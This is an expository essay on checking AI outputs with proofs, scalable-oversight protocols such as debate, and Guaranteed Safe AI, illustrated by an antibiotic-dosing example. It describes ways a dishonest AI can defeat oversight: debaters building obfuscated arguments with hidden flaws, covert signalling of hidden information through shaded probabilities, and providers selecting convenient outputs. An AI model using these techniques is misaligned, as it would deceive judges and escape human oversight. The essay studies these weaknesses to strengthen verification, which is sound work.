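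*Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, by kjfriedo, describes a method for computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves that researchers in Bochum posted at the end of October. For a curve over a b-bit field, its running time is 2^O(b/(log b)^¼). For the widely used curve P-256, where b is 256, this would be about 2¹⁵² if the constant hidden in the O were 1, which is worse than the 2¹²⁸ of existing methods. The true constant could be larger or smaller. No one has reviewed the preprint, it gives no concrete running time for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key with the method.

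Some newer systems rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, because they should withstand quantum computers. Anthropic found a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems that scales far better than earlier ones. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack would require vastly more computing resources than existing attacks against current US standards, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a further attack that ChatGPT wrote at his prompting. It depends on a theorem in the October preprints, and the document says it does not claim a practical attack.

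There may be other results that outsiders cannot assess. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though with no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the accompanying guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published.

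Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, points out that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish the security consequences people attribute to it. That seems right for all the published results here. None of them includes a practical way to find collisions in a standard hash function. Someone vouching for a SNARK in December 2026 should therefore check which commitments it uses, since an argument based on hash trees is now easier to defend than one based on elliptic curves.

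She should also keep a reliable record of the file's date. If somebody learns to forge such files in 2030, an undated file will no longer be good evidence, but one that demonstrably existed in 2026 still will be, because nobody could have forged it then. A Lean proof doesn't have this problem, since anyone can recheck it from the beginning.

### Proving that an agency followed its own rule

In "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), a law review article, Joshua Kroll and six co-authors proposed applying these tools to automated decisions. They argued that publishing the source code, which critics of such decisions often ask to see, is often undesirable, because people may game the rule or learn private data, and often not enough, because outsiders cannot tell whether the agency ran the published code. They wanted what they called procedural regularity, meaning that an agency applies the same announced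 procedure to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person.

Their method combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs:

1. The agency publishes a commitment to its rule before it makes any decisions. The commitment fixes the rule without revealing it.
2. For each person, the agency commits to the data it uses.
3. It announces the decision, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives this result for the committed data.
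4. If the person sues, a court can order the agency to open the commitments and examine the rule.

Suppose a bank commits to approving loans for applicants who earn at least 30,000 dollars and have not defaulted in five years. It refuses an applicant and gives her a valid proof. She knows that the bank did not invent a special rule for her, provided that everyone sees the same published commitment. But the proof would be just as valid if a clerk had typed her income as 3,000 instead of 30,000, or if the rule were unfair, because the bank has proved only that it followed the rule.

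The US visa lottery, one of the article's examples, had a different kind of fault, an error in the program itself. In 2011 the State Department threw out the results because the program had drawn about 90 percent of the winners from the first two days of applications. A proof that the committed program had run correctly would have confirmed that draw. To catch the error, someone would have had to write down that every valid entry must have an equal chance and then check the program against that specification.

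When a decision involves random choices, the agency could run the lottery many times in private, publish the draw it likes best, and attach a valid proof. To prevent this, Kroll and his co-authors have the agency commit to its random seed in advance, and they suggest combining the seed with public randomness that the agency cannot control.

### Proofs of model inference

A trained language model is also a rule, with billions of numerical weights in place of an income threshold. To prove that one run of the model, called an inference, was done correctly, the provider commits to the weights and shows that every multiplication and addition leading to the output was correct. The provider can keep the weights secret, and a customer who pays for a large model can check that she did not get a cheaper one.

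Proving that a model of moderate size was run correctly is possible, but slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. The proof took 388.3 seconds to produce, while a modern graphics card can run the model itself on a page or two of text in about a second. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to verify.

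The same paper offers a much faster alternative. Its prover commits to the record of the run in 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier checks about 3.4 megabytes in 12.44 milliseconds. It is faster because the prover opens only the values along a path through the network, and because what the paper calls separability assumptions replace cryptographic ones. This looks closer to spot-checking an ordinary proof than to checking a PCP. The guarantee holds only if a cheating provider's values would differ noticeably where the verifier checks, which is an assumption about how neural networks behave.

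*NanoZK* (2026) instead uses a separate proof for each layer of the network. With enough machines, the provider can produce all the proofs at once and has to wait only for the slowest. Each proof is about 6.9 kilobytes in networks up to 768 numbers wide, while Llama-2-7B is 4,096 wide. The verifier also has to check that the numbers leaving one layer are the ones entering the next, because otherwise a provider could combine correct layers from different runs.

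Whichever system a provider uses, the proof certifies roughly that there are weights matching the published commitment, and that running this architecture with those weights on this input gives this output. Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,051 is prime and it answers yes. The answer is wrong, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. The provider can still prove that the committed model gave this answer, and the proof will pass every check, because a proof of inference doesn't certify that the answer is correct.

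The commitment identifies a set of weights but does not show how good they are or where they came from. In *NanoZK*, the verifier compares it with the announced identity of the model, so somebody has to vouch that the announced model is the one that auditors examined. The proof also does not show whether the provider ran the model 50 times and presented only the most convenient output. These systems usually work with whole numbers, while models normally run on rounded decimals, so the certified model may be a slightly altered copy of the one the customer used.

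The translation of the model into equations is also part of the trusted base. If a programmer leaves out an equation, the prover can choose some value freely and still pass, much as Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof because one check was missing. Reviewers can examine the translation once for each architecture, but a formal proof that it is correct would be better.

Providers can certify more than single answers. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the public part of the claim is the model's architecture, a training objective, a set of evaluation texts, the commitment to the weights and a single number. The provider proves that the committed model gets that number on those texts, without revealing the weights. A bank could prove in the same way that its approval rates for men and women in a given file differ by less than two percentage points. An auditor could then vouch for that statistic, but could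 vouch for the fairness of the bank's decisions only if people had already agreed that this statistic on this file is what fairness requires.

For many decisions, nobody can write such a statement in advance. Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company broke. A SNARK could show that a committed model produced the list of violations, but whether the list is right depends on what a competent lawyer would conclude from the records. Guan and colleagues point out that existing SNARGs cannot handle a computation that consults an oracle such as this lawyer. The prover would need equations for the lawyer's judgment, which do not exist.

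## Protocols for checking AI answers against human judgment

A lawyer checking an AI model's list of a company's violations can answer small questions, such as whether a particular email admits to a bribe, but there are far too many for her to answer them all. Computer scientists treat her as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings are hidden from the protocol. They look for protocols in which an AI model does the whole analysis and a verifier confirms the result by asking the oracle only a few questions. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

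### Why the earlier methods stop working

A proof system relativizes if its guarantees still hold when the computation can consult any oracle. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because the sum-check protocol evaluates a polynomial that represents the computation at random points, and no such polynomial is available when the oracle is a human judge.

One might try to construct a polynomial from the judge's answers. Suppose there are only two possible questions, numbered 0 and 1, and the judge answers yes (1) to question 0 and no (0) to question 1. The line 1 − x fits both answers and has the value −5 at x = 6. The same construction works for longer lists, but the value at a random point then depends on every answer in the list. If each question is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and the judge would have to answer all of them before anyone could compute a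 single value. Someone who has a whole database can do this calculation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a verifier who can get such values from a reliable source needs only one of them, but nobody can supply them for a human judge.

Chen and her colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which claims that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The team reasons that we can question people but can't write them out as formulas. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, so a guarantee should not depend on how the oracle works. Requiring results to relativize is sensible for questions that only human judgment can settle, but the rule doesn't apply to every use of AI. For example, the question of whether a Lean statement has a proof is exactly specified, so a verifier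 can use methods that don't relativize.

No efficient protocol with a single prover can handle every computation that consults an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* for short arguments about computations that consult a random oracle, which answers each new question at random and gives the same answer if asked again. For the intuition, suppose a procedure asks a judge a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. A dishonest prover can change one answer, do the rest of the calculation correctly, and prove that it did. A PCP would not expose the lie, because it spreads out errors in the calculation, and this calculation has none. The verifier can catch the lie only by asking the judge that particular question, which a small random sample will almost certainly miss.

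### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. In their protocol, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

Debate can handle the procedure with a million questions. Suppose Alice says that the judge would answer yes 500,000 times, and Bob says 499,999. Each must then give separate totals for the first and second halves of the list. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half in the same way, and after at most 20 rounds they disagree about a single question, the only one the judge has to answer. If all of Bob's figures are right, he wins whatever Alice does.

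The method extends to all of PSPACE, whose typical problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game. The debaters can settle this by playing the game, because a perfect first player will win if a forced win exists, and a perfect opponent will win otherwise. The judge looks only at the final position. This is nearly the whole proof that DEBATE = PSPACE, where DEBATE is the class of problems that a fast judge can settle in this way. Unlike IP = PSPACE, the result relativizes, because no step requires a polynomial and the judge can therefore consult an oracle about the final position.

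But unlike interactive proofs, debate assumes that one debater argues for the truth and is as capable as the other. If Alice and Bob both say 500,000 when the right number is 499,999, they have nothing to debate and the wrong total stands. Training is supposed to make the assumption hold by rewarding only the winner, so that each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Chen and her colleagues point out that this works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which Irving and his co-authors had acknowledged might not be true.

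### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The proof that DEBATE = PSPACE also assumes perfect players. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how debate can fail with ordinary players, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can sometimes make a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find.

Factoring provides an example. Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two large primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. She argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. When Bob objects, she splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. Bob has run Rabin's test, so he knows that N is composite and that one of the halves contains a divisor. To win, he has to pick the right half about 1,000 times in a row, but nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers of this size on an ordinary computer, so he will almost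 certainly pick the wrong half at some point. The judge then divides N by a single number that is not one of its factors, finds a remainder, and sides with Alice, who need not know the factors either.

In this case Bob could show the judge a witness from Rabin's test. Many questions about law or science have no such shortcut, and an honest debater who is sure that an argument is wrong may be unable to say where the error is.

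Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both debaters work from a written procedure and Alice can't choose her own argument. An AI model can carry out the procedure in a reasonable time, and some of its steps are questions to the judge. Alice records the result of each step. Bob can repeat the steps to find the first wrong one, and the judge checks only that one. This rules out Alice's argument about N, because nobody could carry out its roughly 10³⁰⁰ divisions.

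Since people do not always give the same answer to the same question, the full protocol works with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out in these steps:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as 1, for instance that a judge would say yes.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, so that neither of them controls the sum. If the fractional part of the sum is at most Alice's probability, the step comes out as 1, and otherwise as 0.
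3. Bob may stop the debate and dispute her probability. The verifier then puts the question to the judge many times and compares the share of yeses with her figure.
4. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step stands.

The number of repetitions in step 3 depends on K, a measure of how strongly small errors in single steps affect the final result. It does not grow with the length of the procedure. But with K = 1, the verifier has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's figure, and the formula requires millions of independent answers to the same question, more than any human judge could give. The constants come from a proof and someone could probably reduce them, but for now the protocol is far from usable with people.

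In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which again lets Alice choose how to break a claim into sub-claims. Bob now estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low, which she can't do reliably unless she knows where the flaw is. The protocol works only for stable arguments, in which slightly different probabilities for the sub-claims would not change the conclusion. The argument about N is unstable because a single false sub-claim among 10³⁰⁰ overturns it.

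Prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove both weaknesses in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her sub-claims, and they debate it in the same way.

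One example is a claim that is true if most of 99 research papers support it. If Alice says that 66 papers do, but fewer than 50 actually do, then at least 17 of her 66 do not support the claim. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, with a better than one in four chance of finding a paper that does not support it. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake would reverse the result, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive to error.

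Suppose each of those papers depends on 99 further claims, and so on for five levels, so that the bottom level has about 9.5 billion claims. If Bob keeps choosing at random, he still reaches a false one at least once in 1,024 attempts on average, and about 4,700 attempts would catch Alice 99 percent of the time. Li and her colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such a problem if it uses the judge only to answer questions.

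The ban on sensitive arguments also affects honest debaters. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, Alice is right, but she will lose unless she can find a less sensitive argument. Surviving such a debate may therefore justify some confidence in a claim, but losing is much weaker evidence that the claim is false.

### Debates with people and language models as judges

Researchers have tested simpler forms of debate than these, but the nearest recent work is on other kinds of exchange. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, tested several prover-verifier protocols on a toy graph isomorphism problem and on language models checking code. Li and her colleagues also mention a 2025 project that trained models in mathematics by having one model criticize a proof and another criticize the criticism.

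In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The debaters had the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate, and language-model judges 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. The judges again did better with debate than when answering on their own if the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

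In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, using questions about a text that the judges had not read. They compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debate and 74 percent after consultancy.

These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern cases where the debaters have information the judge lacks. A quotation from a story the judge hasn't read works rather like a certificate, since the judge can rely on it without trusting the debater. It is less clear that debate helps when the debaters reason better than the judge about material they can all see, which is the harder problem for oversight. Human judges who are right 88 percent of the time still accept a wrong answer in about one debate in eight, and a success rate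 on one set of questions is much weaker than soundness.

The original 2018 experiment used a small neural network as the judge. Two programs had an image of a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset, and one argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose between their answers. Given six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei reported that six pixels chosen in a debate raised this to 88.9 percent.

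### Checking a single prover by sampling

Chen and her colleagues avoid the assumption of an honest debater by restricting the computation instead. A robust computation is one whose output stays the same when someone changes up to a stated small fraction of the oracle's answers. Suppose a procedure asks a judge a million questions, and its output can be wrong only if more than 2 percent of the answers are false. Their simplest protocol then needs just one prover:

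1. The AI model carries out the procedure, records every question and answer, and commits to the record with a hash tree.
2. It supplies a succinct argument that the procedure, given these answers, asks exactly these questions and produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 100 entries at random, and the model opens them.
4. The judge answers those 100 questions, and the verifier accepts if every answer matches the record.

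The argument in step 2 prevents the model from filling the record with easy questions. If the output is wrong and the argument holds, more than 20,000 of the recorded answers must be false. Each random pick misses them with probability less than 0.98, so the chance that all 100 picks miss is at most 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. That chance falls to 1 percent with 228 picks and to one in a million with 684. The same numbers of picks would be enough for a procedure with a billion questions.

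Someone who has run this check with 684 picks can vouch that the procedure, with this judge, gives this output. She has to defend the cryptographic assumptions behind the commitment and the argument, as well as the claim that the procedure is robust. Chen and her colleagues have other versions that need no cryptographic assumption, but their verifier's work grows with the number of questions.

It is hard to say how many real tasks are robust. Chen and her colleagues begin with the task of checking that every passage in a legal contract is correct. This task is not robust, because one bad clause among a thousand makes the right answer no. Sampling could support the weaker claim that at least 98 percent of the passages are correct, but that might not satisfy a client.

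The order of the questions can also matter. If the first question is which country's law applies, one false answer can lead to the wrong questions from then on. The judge might answer all of those correctly, and the output would still be wrong.

Chen and her colleagues suggest that redundancy may make many tasks robust, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This works for a single question, where a cheating prover would have to falsify three answers out of five. But if a procedure has 1,000 questions, any of which can change the result, the prover needs to falsify only one answer in 1,000 when the judge answers each question once. When five people answer each question, the prover needs three in 5,000, an even smaller fraction. The redundancy would have to be in the reasoning, with different lines of evidence for the same conclusion, and the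 paper leaves open when that is possible.

The protocol also depends on how the judge would answer all million questions. In practice the model has to predict these answers, because getting them from the judge would save no work. People also contradict themselves. If a judge's answer differs from an honest model's record 2 percent of the time, all 100 samples will match only about 13 percent of the time, and the verifier will usually reject a correct result. The verifier could allow some mismatches, as the cola tester could lower the pass mark, but this works only if cheating requires clearly more false answers than ordinary disagreement produces. Suppose the judge disagrees with honest records 2 percent of the time and a wrong output needs more than 10 percent false answers. If the verifier takes 300 samples and allows up to 15 mismatches, the chance of rejecting a correct output and the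 chance of accepting a wrong one are each below 1 percent.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography by saving and restoring the model's state, which a verifier cannot do with a human prover. In their protocol, the model computes a long proof without sending it, and the verifier then saves the model's state. The verifier asks for one entry of the proof, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The restored model has no trace of the earlier question, so its answer cannot depend on it. The verifier can therefore treat the answers as entries in a proof that the model fixed in advance, a guarantee that previously came from the hash tree.

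This protocol is also for robust computations, but it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about hash functions or elliptic curves, so the cryptographic results of 2026 do not affect it. It is sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power. It is also faster for the prover. A version with rewinding took 10.6 seconds on the hash calculation that took the proof system Flock 19.8 seconds. But the guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere that the verifier does not also restore. Outsiders have to trust that the verifier controlled the machine, because a list of questions and answers doesn't show that the machine was restored.

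They tested the protocol on MNIST, with a judge of the same design as in the 2018 experiment. The judge receives six pixels of a picture and outputs whether it would classify the picture as a particular digit. The computation runs the judge on many random sets of six pixels from the same picture and outputs the majority answer. With 2²⁶ sets, the judge runs about 67 million times.

The verifier needed a median of about 76 answers from the judge, and this number hardly changed as the computation grew from 256 questions to 67 million. A false claim had less than a one in a trillion chance of passing. So few answers were enough because the computations were very robust: typically, about 31 percent of the judge's answers would have had to be false to change the result, so checking one answer at random had at most a 69 percent chance of missing the false ones. If 2 percent had been enough to change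 the result, the same certainty would have taken about 1,400 answers.

The saving in computing time was smaller. The verifier was slower than the plain computation until there were about seven million questions, and at 67 million it took about an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. But the judge's answers were already in a table, so looking one up took almost no time. With a human judge, the number of questions would matter far more.

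The test shows that the protocol works, but not that anyone needs it for this task. As Guan and colleagues point out, a verifier can estimate a majority without a prover by asking the judge about roughly as many random sets. The protocol should be useful when a procedure does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose its next questions, but Guan and colleagues did not test such cases. They also chose the 50 pictures so that, for each one, the majority of the first 256 answers favored the right digit by a comfortable margin.

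### When the judge is wrong

That selection removed the pictures for which the judge's majority answer was wrong. Suppose someone writes a 5 so badly that the judge classifies it as a 6 on most sets of pixels. An honest model would report that the majority answer is 6, every sampled answer would match, and the verifier would accept. The verifier would be correct to accept, because the proof only establishes agreement with the judge, not whether the judge is right.

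The same is true of human judges. If three lawyers each misread a contract clause 10 percent of the time, independently, their majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if all three learned the same mistaken rule about such clauses, their majority will be wrong wherever that rule matters, and taking more samples will only confirm the mistake. Robustness does not help, because it covers answers that differ from the judge's, and here the judge's own answers are wrong. Debate has the same weakness, since a debater who knows the correct rule still has to persuade a judge who believes the wrong one. People can detect such errors only from outside the protocol, for instance by comparing the judge's answers with court decisions or later events.

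A debate may shape the judge's other beliefs even when it leads to a correct verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that an honest debater can usually choose which true claims to present, in what order and with what emphasis. A model that correctly argues that a company broke a tax law could choose true evidence that also makes the company's director look like a crook. The judge would reach the right verdict about the company but also form an opinion of the director that nobody had tested.

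Holland and colleagues analyze mathematically how Alice can signal irrelevant information in doubly-efficient debate. Her probabilities only have to be accurate to within a small margin, so she can shade them slightly up or down according to a hidden fact irrelevant to the question. Bob can't successfully challenge such small deviations, but over many steps they form a pattern, and the information about the hidden fact grows in proportion to the number of steps. The analysis measures what the transcript reveals, not whether a human judge would notice it or change her mind because of it, so it doesn't show how serious the effect would be in practice. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the verifier look for persistent deviations over a run of steps. This takes more work and limits only the kind of signal they studied.

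All the single-prover protocols also need a written procedure. For the company's records, someone has to specify which questions to put to the lawyer, in what order, and how her answers combine into a list of violations. Chen and her colleagues name as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation, as when people train an AI system to do something they do not know how to do themselves. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues requires less, because Alice can propose the breakdown into sub-claims as she goes. But the two sides still have to agree beforehand on how the answers to sub-claims settle a claim, and the judge has to be able to confirm that each breakdown is fair. For a question such as whether a research plan deserves funding, people may not agree even on how those answers would settle it.

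## Where AI decisions differ from theorems

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to recommend doses of an antibiotic. The drug clears serious infections, but too much of it in the body can permanently damage hearing. The hospital's written rule is 4 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, or half that if a recent blood test shows that the kidneys are working poorly. For a patient who weighs 50 kilograms and has healthy kidneys, the model recommends 200 milligrams a day. A doctor has to decide whether to vouch for the dose by signing the prescription.

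### Four claims about one dose

If she signs, she relies on four claims:

1. The model that the hospital approved produced this recommendation.
2. The recommendation meets the written rule.
3. The patient's record matches the patient.
4. The rule captures what is good for the patient.

Proof methods can establish the first two. A proof of model inference can show that the approved weights gave this output for this record. Multiplying 4 by 50 shows that the output meets the rule. A formal proof could also show that the hospital's checking program never accepts a dose that breaks the rule, whatever the record contains.

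But suppose a nurse weighs the patient in pounds and types 110 into a field meant for kilograms. The model correctly multiplies 110 by 4 and recommends 440 milligrams. The proof of inference is valid, yet the patient gets more than twice the intended dose. Or suppose the record is right, but the patient has already lost some of his hearing, which the rule doesn't account for. Then 200 milligrams meets the rule but may still be too much for him.

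A theorem leaves much less room for such errors. Nobody has to weigh anything to state the Riemann Hypothesis, and mathematicians agree on what it means without needing a proof.

### The case for extending proof to AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that proof can cover more than the first two claims. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the outputs meet the specification, relative to the world model.

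For the antibiotic, the world model could be a set of equations for how the body removes the drug. The specification could be that the amount in the patient's body stays below 500 milligrams. The AI model would propose a treatment with a proof that it keeps the drug below this limit, and the hospital would give the drug only if the verifier accepted the proof. Nobody would need to understand the AI model or read the proof. As with the linear programs in the Kepler proof, people would need to trust only a small checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be a few hundred lines of code.

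They argue that testing alone is not enough, because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade with better engineering theory. The comparison is good evidence for building models of the world but weaker evidence for proof, since engineers made bridges safer with approximate theory and generous margins.

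Their other main argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A doctor who trusts the AI model because it did well in tests is also assuming something about how the drug acts, but nobody has written that assumption down for others to dispute.

### Turning a goal into a rule

"Good for the patient" has no short definition that doctors agree on, so a hospital has to write a rule that stands in for it. Each step from the goal to the formal rule can introduce a mistake. Suppose the guideline for a drug calls for 4 milligrams per kilogram daily, in two doses. That means 2 milligrams per kilogram twice a day, but a programmer might read it as 4 milligrams per kilogram twice a day. The formal rule would be well formed and the checker would apply it correctly, but a 50-kilogram patient would get 400 milligrams a day instead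 of 200.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, so verification may give false assurance. Kevin Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem was also well formed and wrong, but nobody could have proved it, because it was false. A faulty dosing rule lacks this safeguard, because some dose nearly always satisfies it.

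Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answers this worry in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She points out that a safety specification can just define the states a system must never enter, which is easier to write and agree on than a specification that captures everything people want. The 500-milligram limit is such a specification, and two doctors who disagree about the best dose might both accept it.

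Keeping the drug below 500 milligrams is a good way to prevent one kind of harm, but a dose of zero also meets that requirement. The hospital must also require that enough of the drug reaches the infection to clear it, which is harder to formalize. One of the possible systems Dalrymple and colleagues describe is a medical adviser, specified to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. That specification restates the goal without giving a verifier anything to check.

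A written rule can also be too complicated for a checker to apply in every case. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal verifier can certify every output that complies with a policy if the outputs can be arbitrarily complex. This limit matters little for a rule that can be checked with one multiplication. Where it does matter, a sound verifier will reject some acceptable outputs, which is inconvenient but safer than accepting bad ones.

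### Premises about the patient

Every formal proof starts from assumptions. A Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, if one were found, would normally rest on three axioms that all Lean users share. A proof that a dose is right would also need assumptions such as "this patient weighs 50 kilograms" and "his kidneys are healthy", which differ for each patient and may be false by the evening.

Better measurement helps. A scale could send its readings straight to the record with the units attached, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that would reveal any tampering. Two nurses could also weigh the patient separately. If each is wrong one time in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in 10,000. But if the second nurse copies the first nurse's figure, her check adds nothing. Even a perfect scale can't show that the right patient was standing on it.

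Assumptions about how a drug acts are harder to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. People have to learn those facts from data.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees of AI safety are unrealistic in the near term because proofs are about symbols and the world is not a system of symbols. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, you would have to simulate some 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

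This is a strong argument against predicting exactly what a drug or a virus will do, but a guarantee may need much less than that. Doctors can measure how fast patients' bodies clear a drug without simulating any cells. Agustin Martinez Suñe also objected that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a simpler objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because she still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He seems right that the model still has to be checked, but checking it may be easier than judging safety directly.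 A doctor may find it hard to judge whether a ten-day course of treatment is safe, but much easier to judge whether patients like this one remove at least a quarter of the drug each day.

### Effects that build up over days

The amount of the drug in the patient's body depends on earlier doses as well as the latest one. Suppose his body removes half of the drug between one daily dose and the next. Right after the first dose he has 200 milligrams. Half of that is left when he takes the second dose, which brings the total to 300. After the third dose it is 350, and after the fourth it is 375. The total approaches 400 but never reaches it, so it is easy to prove that he stays below the limit of 500.

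But his kidneys may get worse during the treatment, and then the proof's assumption would no longer hold. If his body removes only a quarter of the drug each day, the totals are 200, 350, 462.5 and about 547, so the fourth dose takes him over the limit even though the proof was correct.

Ammann's reply to critics describes how a cautious model would deal with this without predicting exactly how well the kidneys will work. It might assume only that they remove at least a quarter of the drug each day, which gives an upper bound of 462.5 milligrams after three doses. The verifier could then approve three days of treatment and require a new blood test before the fourth dose. Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods are still useful if someone monitors the system and it can fall back on a safer plan.

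The hospital could instead lower the dose to 125 milligrams. The total would then stay below 500 however long the treatment lasted, even if the body removed only a quarter each day. But if the patient's kidneys stayed healthy, the total would approach 250 milligrams instead of 400, which might be too little to clear the infection. Ammann accepts a similar drawback in an example about viruses. A test that rejected every virus whose proteins might let it enter a human cell would also reject some useful gene therapies.

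Even the cautious model can be wrong. If the kidneys stop working altogether, the third dose brings the total to 600. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors by including the chance that the model is wrong. If a model has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong on any given day, a proof covering ten days supports at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, confidence in the real outcome. For the antibiotic, the 1 percent would have to come from experience with earlier patients, so the guarantee depends partly on a track record.

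Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, favored monitoring but called it "entirely pointless" for anyone who thinks there is already a guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee depends on an assumption about the kidneys and the blood test checks that assumption. But the word "guaranteed" does suggest more than a conditional promise.

Monitoring also has to catch the problem in time. A hearing test would not be enough, because any damage it showed would already be permanent. Stopping the drug is not always safe either, since the infection may kill the patient. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. Mathematicians can usually discover a mistake late without serious harm, as they did when they dropped Kempe's proof after accepting it for eleven years.

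### Disputed standards

Suppose 200 milligrams a day cures 90 patients in 100 and damages the hearing of two, while 250 milligrams cures 93 and damages the hearing of six. A violinist might choose the lower dose, and a man with a weak heart might choose the higher one. Two doctors could agree on these numbers and still disagree about which dose the rule should require. Mathematicians also disagree about what matters, such as whether a proof should explain its theorem, but that disagreement does not affect whether the theorem is true.

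People can often settle such disputes well enough to write a rule. For example, they could let each patient choose, or have a public body set the acceptable risk of hearing loss. A checker can apply that rule as easily as any other. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in formal specifications because regulators and the public can read them and object.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a research program based on these ideas. *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 account of the program by its director, Ammann, covers work on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

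This answers the objection for many purposes. If the patient can choose, his choice becomes another entry in the record, and a doctor can make sure he understood the question. But a fair procedure shows only that the hospital was entitled to adopt the rule. Someone who vouches for the dose can then say it meets the agreed standard, but people who think the standard is wrong have no reason to accept the dose as right.

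### Systems trained to pass the check

The checks on Alpöge's proof did not depend on his honesty. But a dosing rule is only a stand-in for the patient's good, so it matters a great deal how someone searches for a treatment that meets the rule.

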